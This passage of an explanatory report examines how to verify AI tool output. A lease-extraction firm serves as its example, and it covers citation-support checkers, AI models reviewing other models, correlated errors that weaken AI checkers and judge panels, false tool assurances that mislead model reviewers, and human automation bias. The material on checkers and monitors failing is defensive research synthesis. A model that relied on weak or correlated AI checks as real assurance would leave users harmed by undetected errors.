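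The lease firm could have its tool copy the sentence that contains each date. If a program finds that sentence in the lease and the date in the sentence, the tool has not invented the date. But the sentence might be about a rent review, or a later clause might cancel it. An exact quotation can also mislead if it stops just before the words "unless the tenant is in arrears". The program can show a clerk the surrounding paragraph to make such mistakes easier to see.

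### Whether the source supports the claim

Suppose an AI-written report states that the Jacobian conjecture is false in two or more dimensions, and cites Tao's post. A citation checker extracts the author, title and date, finds the post online and confirms that every detail matches. It correctly classifies the reference as real. The report could even quote the post accurately, because the post contains the words "the conjecture is false in three dimensions".

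A source-support checker divides the claim into two parts, one about three or more dimensions and one about two, and retrieves the passages about each. According to the post, the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions but remains open in two. The checker should classify the first part as supported and the second as contradicted. The author can then correct the report by changing "two" to "three".

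A checker needs to divide a cited sentence into separate statements before comparing it with the source. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) points out that such a sentence may combine several statements, including some that nobody would expect the source to support. A checker that looks for the whole sentence may retrieve the wrong passage or reject a reasonable citation.

Unsupported claims are much more common than broken links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models write research reports, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the statement. GPT-5.4's links all worked and 94 per cent led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 48 per cent of its statements. Among the leading models, the share of supported statements ranged from 39 to 77 per cent. When the researchers raised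 the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, its share fell from 79 to 17 per cent.

These figures may be too harsh, because the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. They also depend on a language model's judgement, which the researchers compared with their own in only 50 to 100 cases. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), two models assessed 4,649 biomedical citations that led to real papers. One rated 15.9 per cent of them as not supporting the claim, and the other 10.6 per cent.

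Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations that they called unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 per cent. The researchers also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled, with very different results:

| Checker | Supported claims it flagged | Unsupported claims it missed |
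|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 8% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 75% | 3% |

Much of the difference comes from where each checker draws the line. The three were about equally good at ranking claims from least to most supported, so a firm can choose a cheap one and set its own cut-off. For this, Goo and colleagues use a method called split conformal prediction. Suppose a firm has 99 claims that people have found to be unsupported. It has the checker score them, puts the scores in order and takes the 90th lowest as the cut-off. If the checker then flags every claim with that score or less, it will catch a new unsupported claim at least 90 per cent of the time. In general, with n examples and an acceptable miss rate of α, the cut-off is the kth lowest score, where

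k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee applies only if new unsupported claims are like the 99 examples. If they are harder to spot, the checker will miss more. The method also sets no limit on false alarms, so the firm has to measure those separately on claims it knows are supported.

### Finding what is missing

A report can pass all these checks and still leave out the most important study, because the checkers examine only the references it includes. An automatic check can find an omission only if someone has specified what the output must contain.

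Some requirements are easy to state, such as that 1,000 leases should produce 1,000 results, each with either a break date or the words "no date found". Checking this catches leases that the tool skipped, but not leases where it overlooked the break clause. To find those, a program can search each lease for words such as "break", "terminate" and "determine" (which in older leases often means "end") and flag any lease that contains them but has no break date in its result. The search will produce many false alarms, since most leases let the landlord end the tenancy if the rent is unpaid. It will also miss a break right that the landlord granted in a separate letter, unless the firm requires the letter to be in the file.

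## Using AI to check AI

Calendar rules and database lookups cannot determine whether a break date comes from the right clause. A language model can read the clause and assess this for a few pence, so a firm may want to use one AI tool to check another. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the tool it checks.

### Asking a model to review an answer

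The simplest method is to ask the model that wrote an answer to look for mistakes in it, either in the same conversation or in a new session where it sees only the finished work. The firm can also give the work to a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared these options. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and plant five errors in each, then counted how many of the 150 errors each reviewer found:

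| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Share of its findings that were planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, second pass in the same conversation | 23% | 21% |
| Claude, new session | 27% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% |

On average, each reviewer found fewer than half of the errors. Starting a new session made little difference, and a second pass did worse than the first. GPT-5.4 found the most, but its lead over Claude in a new session could be due to chance on a score that combines both columns. The right-hand column probably understates the reviewers' accuracy, because some of their other findings may have been real faults that nobody planted. In Ahuja's tests, self-verification also did not make answers more accurate.

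One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the tutorials, every set-up with a different model scored higher than every set-up with Claude, but on the programs, Claude in a new session scored highest. These results are rough because a script matched the findings to the planted errors by line number and keyword, and Song did not check the matches by hand.

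Developers often use a second model as a judge to mark a model's answers right or wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple version of this, using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it got wrong. The overrating was worst for models from the judge's own provider.

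### Repeated answers and stated confidence

Other methods look for signs that a model is guessing. A model that guesses a date may give a different one each time, so a program can ask the question five times and flag the lease if the answers disagree. The program has to recognise that "24 June 2028" and "the tenant may leave on 24.6.28" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, does this by grouping answers by meaning and then measuring how widely they are spread. In a simple version, if a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

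−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If three agree and the other two give dates that differ from theirs and from each other, the entropy is about 1.4. A high value is a reason to check the lease. A value of 0 shows only that the model is consistent, and it may be giving the same wrong date each time.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is and have a person check every answer below a threshold such as 90 per cent. A variant is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "false" as the score. This variant works only if the provider reveals the probabilities.

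All these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a person steps in. Researchers compare methods across all possible thresholds using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged. The area under this curve is the AUC used earlier. Here, it is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one.

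Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detection methods on 17 sets of tasks. The table gives the range of AUCs across the four models that they tested fully:

| Method | Answering questions | Answering from retrieved documents | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.68–0.77 | 0.54–0.73 | 0.59–0.64 |
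| Checking repeated answers for contradictions | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |
| MIND, which uses the model's internal signals | 0.75–0.78 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.59–0.67 |

Semantic entropy did worse than simpler methods here, and no method was reliable on every task. MIND did well, but users of most commercial tools can't access the model's internal signals. Li and colleagues used small open models, so the figures may not hold for leading models. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify wrong answers, although it had reference answers for comparison.

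A detector with an AUC of 0.74, the highest in the table for repeated answers to questions, would save the lease firm little. Suppose the firm used it to choose which dates the clerk checks, and that the scores of right and wrong dates follow bell curves of equal width. To flag 16 of the month's 20 wrong dates, the detector would also flag about 460 right ones. The clerk would find about 13 of the 16. The checks would cost £1,440 and the remaining errors £3,600, so the firm would pay about £5,000, the same as when the clerk checks everything. The best threshold would reduce this to £4,700. With an AUC of 0.84 the total would be about £4,200, but the firm can get the same result by having the clerk check only the scans.

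### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose the firm sends every date to two AI checkers, each of which misses 20 per cent of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent, will pass both. But an error that one checker misses may also be harder for the other to see. Let m be the miss rate of each checker and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. The share of errors that passes both is then

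m² + ρm(1 − m)

The first term is the share that two independent checkers would miss. The second is the extra share that gets through because they tend to miss the same errors. For the firm's 20 wrong dates a month, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that pass both | Wrong dates left | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.8 | £400 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.4 | £1,200 |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | £2,000 |

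One checker alone would leave four wrong dates. At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker still saves £800 a month, probably far more than it costs. But a firm that assumed the two checkers were independent would have three times as many wrong dates as it expected, and might have stopped other checks because of that assumption.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote of their outputs. This method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work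 with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would still make the same mistakes in the difficult parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were very similar.

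*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the first 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures had one cause. Two conditions in the specification depend on the smallest circle that covers three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger if the points are nearly in a line. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models often failed on exactly the same inputs.

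Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the method, but one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three failed 419 times, almost as often as an ordinary program with the circle error.

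### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured shared errors in more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A more accurate checker may therefore make fewer errors, but those it does make may be more like the tool's own.

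A panel of judges has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. If k judges all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the number of independent votes that they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

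For these nine judges, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas those of nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on these sentences and better on two other sets.

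Kohli used sentences on which people often disagree and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' errors are really differences of opinion. The date in a lease is usually less debatable. But Kohli's panel was also worth only about two votes when it had to choose the better of two answers, and researchers have found correlated errors on other tasks:

- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the average correlation between models from six companies was 0.43. This came from only 41 questions, and the figure changed with the method of scoring.
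- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with 0.6 for two different models. Averaging many answers from one model therefore removes little of its error.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three companies' models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation was 0.77. Some of this is unavoidable because some events surprise everyone, but the paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

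These are correlations between wrong answers, but a firm needs the correlation between missed errors. Song's counts allow a rough estimate. In the reviews where the two models together found 85 of the 150 errors, Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have been missed by both models. The actual number was 65, which gives a correlation of about 0.3. With that correlation, two checkers that each miss 20 per cent of errors would together let through about 9 per cent.

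### The instrument that tested Hubble's mirror

After NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in 1990, its pictures were blurred because the main mirror had the wrong shape. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had measured the mirror with a reflective null corrector, an optical device that reveals very small departures from the intended shape. NASA's *Hubble Space Telescope*, a paper on the lessons of the failure, traces the fault to the assembly of this device. NASA's first tests found that spacings inside it were about a millimetre out (Los Angeles Times, 1990). In *Hubble's mirror*, the astronomer Bill Jefferys (1992), who attended many of the reviews, writes that one lens was 1.3 mm out of position.

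Perkin-Elmer had therefore shaped the mirror very accurately to match a faulty reference. Measuring it again with the same device would have confirmed the wrong shape. An AI checker can fail the same way if it works from the same faulty text as the tool it checks. If a scanning program has turned 2028 into 2023, any number of models working from the scanned text can give the same wrong year.

The investigating committee found that Perkin-Elmer had other data showing the fault at times during manufacture. Senior staff dismissed the data as the product of faulty test equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times. *OPTI 521 synopsis* (2016), from the University of Arizona's optics college, adds that a tight budget and schedule prevented full independent testing.

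A firm can make the same mistake when a cheap checker disagrees with an expensive tool that has a good record. Someone will be inclined to dismiss the warning as a false alarm, and will usually be right. The firm should still decide beforehand that someone will open the lease whenever the two disagree, without first discussing which is more trustworthy. If the checker raises so many false alarms that this takes too long, the firm needs a better checker.

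### False assurances from an earlier check

Firms often run checks in sequence, so that a later checker sees the results of an earlier one. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when those results are wrong. They asked language models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code and gave them notes in the style of a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes contained a false assurance that the code had a safety check, and others contained a false alarm that an existing check was missing. A model could disprove either claim by reading the code it was given.

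False assurances did more harm than false alarms. One DeepSeek model found 75 per cent of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true and 64 per cent when they gave false assurances. In a later test, four of seven models did 13 to 19 percentage points worse when given false assurances. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy, and sometimes improved it. The DeepSeek model disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances.

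When Liu and Gao asked the model to check each claim separately, it refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. They suggest that a warning about a missing check leads the model to search for that check, while an assurance gives it a reason to move on without searching. The model's written answers fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

Changing the instructions did not reliably improve flaw detection. In the first trial, presenting the assurances as unverified claims raised detection by 18 points, but on new code the gain was much smaller and could have been chance. It worked better to have the model first check every claim against the code in a separate step, then look for flaws with the refuted claims listed as false. On new code, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate from 54 to 66 per cent. The gain for a second model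 was half as large and not statistically significant.

The firm should therefore not show a later AI checker that an earlier one has approved a date. It can have the second checker extract the date from the lease independently, then use an ordinary program to compare the two dates.

### Three rounds of AI review

Steven Feldman, a lawyer in New York, filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He later testified that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a legal research service with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then ran the whole brief through AI again. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

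Feldman suggested that the automated review had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla did not believe him and found that he had used AI to produce the citations and had never properly verified them. The case is therefore poor evidence of how well the review tools work, since nobody established exactly what they did. Even by Feldman's account, nobody had read the cases. He had also told a lawyer for another defendant that his tools could not verify citations to Westlaw.

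While the court was looking into the first brief, Feldman filed a letter with a false quotation and then a second brief that cited another non-existent case. In February 2026 Failla entered judgment against his client without a trial. That October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the false citations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

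Looking up each case name in a legal database would have caught the invented cases, but checking them with three more language models that had no access to the database might not have.

### When an AI checker adds assurance

An AI checker is most useful when it has evidence that the first tool did not use. For a lease, this could be the original page image instead of the scanned text, or a later letter that changed the break date. If both tools must use the same document, the checker can at least use a different method, such as listing every right to end the lease early, with page numbers, while the first tool looks for a single date. A model from another provider may help, but the circle error in Ron and colleagues' experiment shows that different providers' models can misread an instruction in the same way.

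The firm also has to measure the checker's detection rate. The best test cases are wrong dates that the tool has produced, mixed with correct ones to measure false alarms too. If the checker flags 80 of 100 wrong dates, its true detection rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. With a 2 per cent error rate, it takes about 5,000 leases to collect 100 wrong dates, so a firm may need to plant some errors at first. Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones, and several of the citation checkers described earlier did much worse on real errors. A firm with two checkers should run both on the same cases and count the errors that both miss, instead of multiplying their miss rates.

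The overlap can decide whether the firm still needs its clerk. Suppose an AI checker costs 5p per lease and catches half of the wrong dates. Ignoring false alarms, the firm would spend £50 a month on the checker and lose £5,000 on the 10 errors it misses, about the same total cost as using the clerk alone. If the clerk also checks every lease, and the clerk's misses are independent of the checker's, the clerk will find 8 of those 10 errors, saving £4,000 for £3,000. But if the checker misses every error that the clerk misses, the clerk will find only 6 of the 10 and save £3,000, the same amount the clerk's checking costs.

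## Human review and why reviewers miss errors

The last check on an AI tool's output is usually a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields, in which 74 per cent of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation. In the lease example so far, the clerk is assumed to catch 80 per cent of wrong dates. A firm shouldn't count on that figure until it has measured how many errors its own reviewers catch, because reviewers in experiments have often caught a far smaller share.

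### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output, or to miss what the aid does not flag. It lets through two kinds of error. An error of commission is a mistake in the output. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which software reading heart traces had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent they prescribed drugs the patient did not need. An error of omission is something missing from the output, such as a break clause that a tool overlooked in a lease. This kind is harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look for it.

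*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
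|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first column shows how often the radiologists accepted correct advice. The second shows roughly how often they caught wrong advice, though a radiologist could also reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. A tool in clinical use would probably be wrong less often than the 12 times in 40 tested here, so the figures may not apply in a hospital.

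AI training does not prevent the problem either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

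*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

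These scores measure the quality of the diagnoses, not how often a physician caught a wrong recommendation, but they allow a rough estimate. If the second group did as well as the first on its three cases with sound advice, it must have averaged only about 62 per cent on the three with errors. Since both groups had AI advice, the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals which suggests that it is. Correct AI advice made their decisions much more accurate than having no advice, while wrong advice made them less accurate.

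Reviewers can also work hard at checks that could never have revealed the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, eye movements and heart rate of 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, had a defect that made an automatic check fail, or had a silent defect that passed all the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling very confident. Some ran general checks that did not test the faulty part, and some produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

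In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that good results lead people to stop checking. One participant said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had started checking more carefully after an AI tool cited an article that did not exist.

### Why people miss rare errors

Airport screeners and radiologists spend most of their time looking at images with nothing to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether this affects how well people search. In a simulated baggage-screening task, people missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets the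 prevalence effect.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) discuss three possible causes of this effect. People who rarely find a target may give up each search sooner, they may want stronger evidence before they call something a target, or their eyes may be drawn less to features that a target would have.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found this effect in airport screeners who had just completed their training (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). In a study described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30 per cent of cancers when the images were mixed into their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 per cent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

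People are also more likely to miss types of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A clerk may therefore become good at noticing misread digits, which are common, but still overlook a rarer error, such as a date that a later letter has changed.

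As an AI tool improves, its errors become rarer, so the people who review its output may catch a smaller share of them. Even so, fewer errors usually get through. If 500 of 1,000 images contain a target, someone who misses 7 per cent of targets overlooks 35. If only ten images contain one, someone who misses 30 per cent overlooks three. Suppose an update reduces the lease tool's errors from 20 a month to 2, and the clerk's detection rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The number of wrong dates that get through falls from 4 a month to 0.8, which is still twice the 0.4 the firm would expect if it assumed the clerk was still catching 80 per cent.

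The total number of errors can rise if the firm uses the better tool to do more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency makes 50% more harmful approvals. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the more accurate an AI tool is, the more an employer has to pay its supervisors to stay vigilant.

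All these experiments used pictures, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to documents. The effect may be small when a reviewer compares one date with the page it came from, because that is less like a search. Looking through a 60-page lease for a break clause the tool may have missed is much more like looking for a knife in a suitcase.

### How people check in practice

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, asked researchers who write code to describe one occasion on which they had used an AI tool, and how they had decided that the result was acceptable. They analysed 506 accounts, most of them from American universities. Many people mentioned more than one method:

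| How they checked the code | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read it | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

Running a program shows whether it crashes, but not whether its results are right. Automated tests were rare, although 28.7 per cent of these researchers said they regularly used unit tests, which check small parts of a program. O'Brien and colleagues counted only the checks stated explicitly in each account, so they may have missed some that researchers did but did not write down.

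The researchers also rated how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the tool's output. These ratings were not reliably related to the methods they reported using. People were more confident if they trusted the tool, or trusted their own ability to do the task without it. A manager who asks a reviewer "are you sure?" therefore learns little about how well the reviewer checked. Asking what the reviewer compared the output with is better.

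Trust in the tool may also lead reviewers to check less. O'Brien and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues. People who were more confident in an AI tool reported less critical scrutiny of its output, while people who were more confident in themselves reported more. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show whether the trust or the lack of scrutiny came first.

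People use a mix of methods to check information. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a news-style article based on statistics, the data behind it, and a browser extension with four tools. Two tools used AI to check a claim or answer questions about it, and the other two let people look through the data table or draw charts from it. Some participants asked the AI first and then confirmed its answer themselves, some worked by hand and used the AI as a supplement, and some did both side by side. Participants relied mainly on charts to test the AI's conclusions.

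The participants trusted the AI more when several tools agreed and less when its answers were inconsistent. Trusting agreement is sensible if one of the tools is a chart drawn directly from the data, but agreement between two AI tools is much weaker evidence.

### Deciding first and making the check easier

A reviewer who has already reached an answer is less likely to adopt the one the tool gives. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to engage with the task before seeing the advice, though this took them more effort. But if the clerk had to find every break date before seeing the tool's answers, the firm would save nothing by using the tool.

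A quicker check is possible because the lease tool gives a page number. The screen can show the clerk that page but hide the tool's date. The clerk types in the date on the page, and a program compares the two. The clerk cannot simply accept the tool's date, and the firm gets a record of every comparison. But if the tool took its date from the wrong clause, the page number will lead the clerk to that clause too. For its most valuable leases, the firm could hide the page number as well.

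O'Brien and colleagues and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* both cite research that found people also defer to AI more when its output takes more effort to check. Making checks quicker may therefore also make them better. Showing an image of the clause beside the date will probably help reviewers more than reminding them to be careful. In a report with citations, a link that opens at the relevant paragraph saves the reader from searching a 200-page document, though it helps catch errors only if someone opens it.

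### Explanations, warnings and workload

The evidence that explanations help reviewers is poor. In experiments that O'Brien and colleagues cite, explanations made people rely more on an AI tool whether or not it was right. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues cite a study of fact-checking in which only one of five kinds of explanation improved people's performance, and only marginally. The lease tool could justify a wrong date by writing "the tenant may leave on the fifth anniversary of the start date", which sounds convincing even if the clause refers to the landlord. The words of the clause are more useful because the clerk can check them.

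A warning about a particular output may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all trained in AI. They evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged scores from three models of different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

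The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The lights also come from AI models, so a wrong recommendation can get a green light. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the lights may look less closely than one who never had them. In one study that O'Brien and colleagues cite, a different cue, highlighting the words that a model had been least sure of, did not change what programmers did.

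Even a careful reviewer needs enough time. Suppose the clerk takes six minutes to check each lease and has 1,000 leases a month, which adds up to 100 hours. If the firm triples its business, the same checks will take 300 hours, about twice as long as one person works in a month. Unless the firm hires someone or decides which leases to leave unchecked, the clerk will have to rush. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that organisations should accept only as many AI outputs as their reviewers can handle. Although the paper relies on reasoning and simulation rather than a trial, the arithmetic behind its argument is hard to dispute.

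A buyer can run tests to estimate how much human review each tool will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

More time does not necessarily make people search better. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, including making people wait before they could answer and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether a second reader reduces the effect.

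If a firm does use several readers, how it combines their answers matters. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51 per cent of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. The reason is simple arithmetic. If each reader has a probability p of catching an error, independently of the others, the probability that at least two out of three catch it is

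p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When each reviewer is less than 50 per cent likely to catch an error, a majority vote of three reviewers is less likely to catch it than one reviewer alone. If three clerks checking a lease each catch 40 per cent of a difficult kind of error, a majority vote catches only 35 per cent. If the firm reopens the lease whenever any clerk objects, it catches 78 per cent, but it also has to deal with every clerk's false alarms. In practice the gain will be smaller, since people tend to miss the same errors.

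### Planted errors

Many countries require airports to test their screeners on the job. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a fake image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. The system records each screener's results, and screeners who fall below a set monthly standard have to take more training.

Planted targets can also improve the search itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried against the prevalence effect. The only one that worked was to insert short bursts of images in which targets were common and tell people how they had done, but this also caused more false alarms. Becker and colleagues repeated this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among L shapes, and found that scattering the planted targets through the task worked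 about as well as a burst. In a later experiment, 32 students found 75.6 per cent of the real targets when there were planted ones, up from 68.0 per cent without them, with no significant change in false alarms.

The benefit of planting errors depends on which errors someone plants. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters but planted only one of them, people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planted targets drew people's eyes towards shapes like the one planted most often, rather than making them examine more of the display. A firm that plants only misread digits should therefore not expect its clerk to get better at noticing missing clauses.

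Epping and colleagues tested a similar method on a commercial platform where 290 people labelled blood cells for prizes. A third of the images had known answers, which people saw after responding. Of the images without known answers, 20 per cent showed cancerous cells. When 20 per cent of the images with known answers also showed cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of cancerous cells. Raising the share in the images with known answers to 50 per cent reduced the misses but increased false alarms.

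They also had some people give a probability instead of answering yes or no. This let them correct for people's reluctance to report something rare. They used the images with known answers to find two numbers, α and β, that turned a stated probability p into a more accurate one, q:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.4, a stated probability of 30 per cent becomes 63 per cent, which changes the image's classification from healthy to cancerous. When 20 per cent of the known answers were cancerous, combining nine people's yes-or-no votes missed 28 per cent of cancerous cells. Combining nine people's probabilities, corrected individually and then again as a group, missed about 9 per cent and raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of healthy cells. A firm with one clerk can't pool answers this way, but it can add an "unsure" button so that the clerk doesn't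 have to approve a date they doubt.

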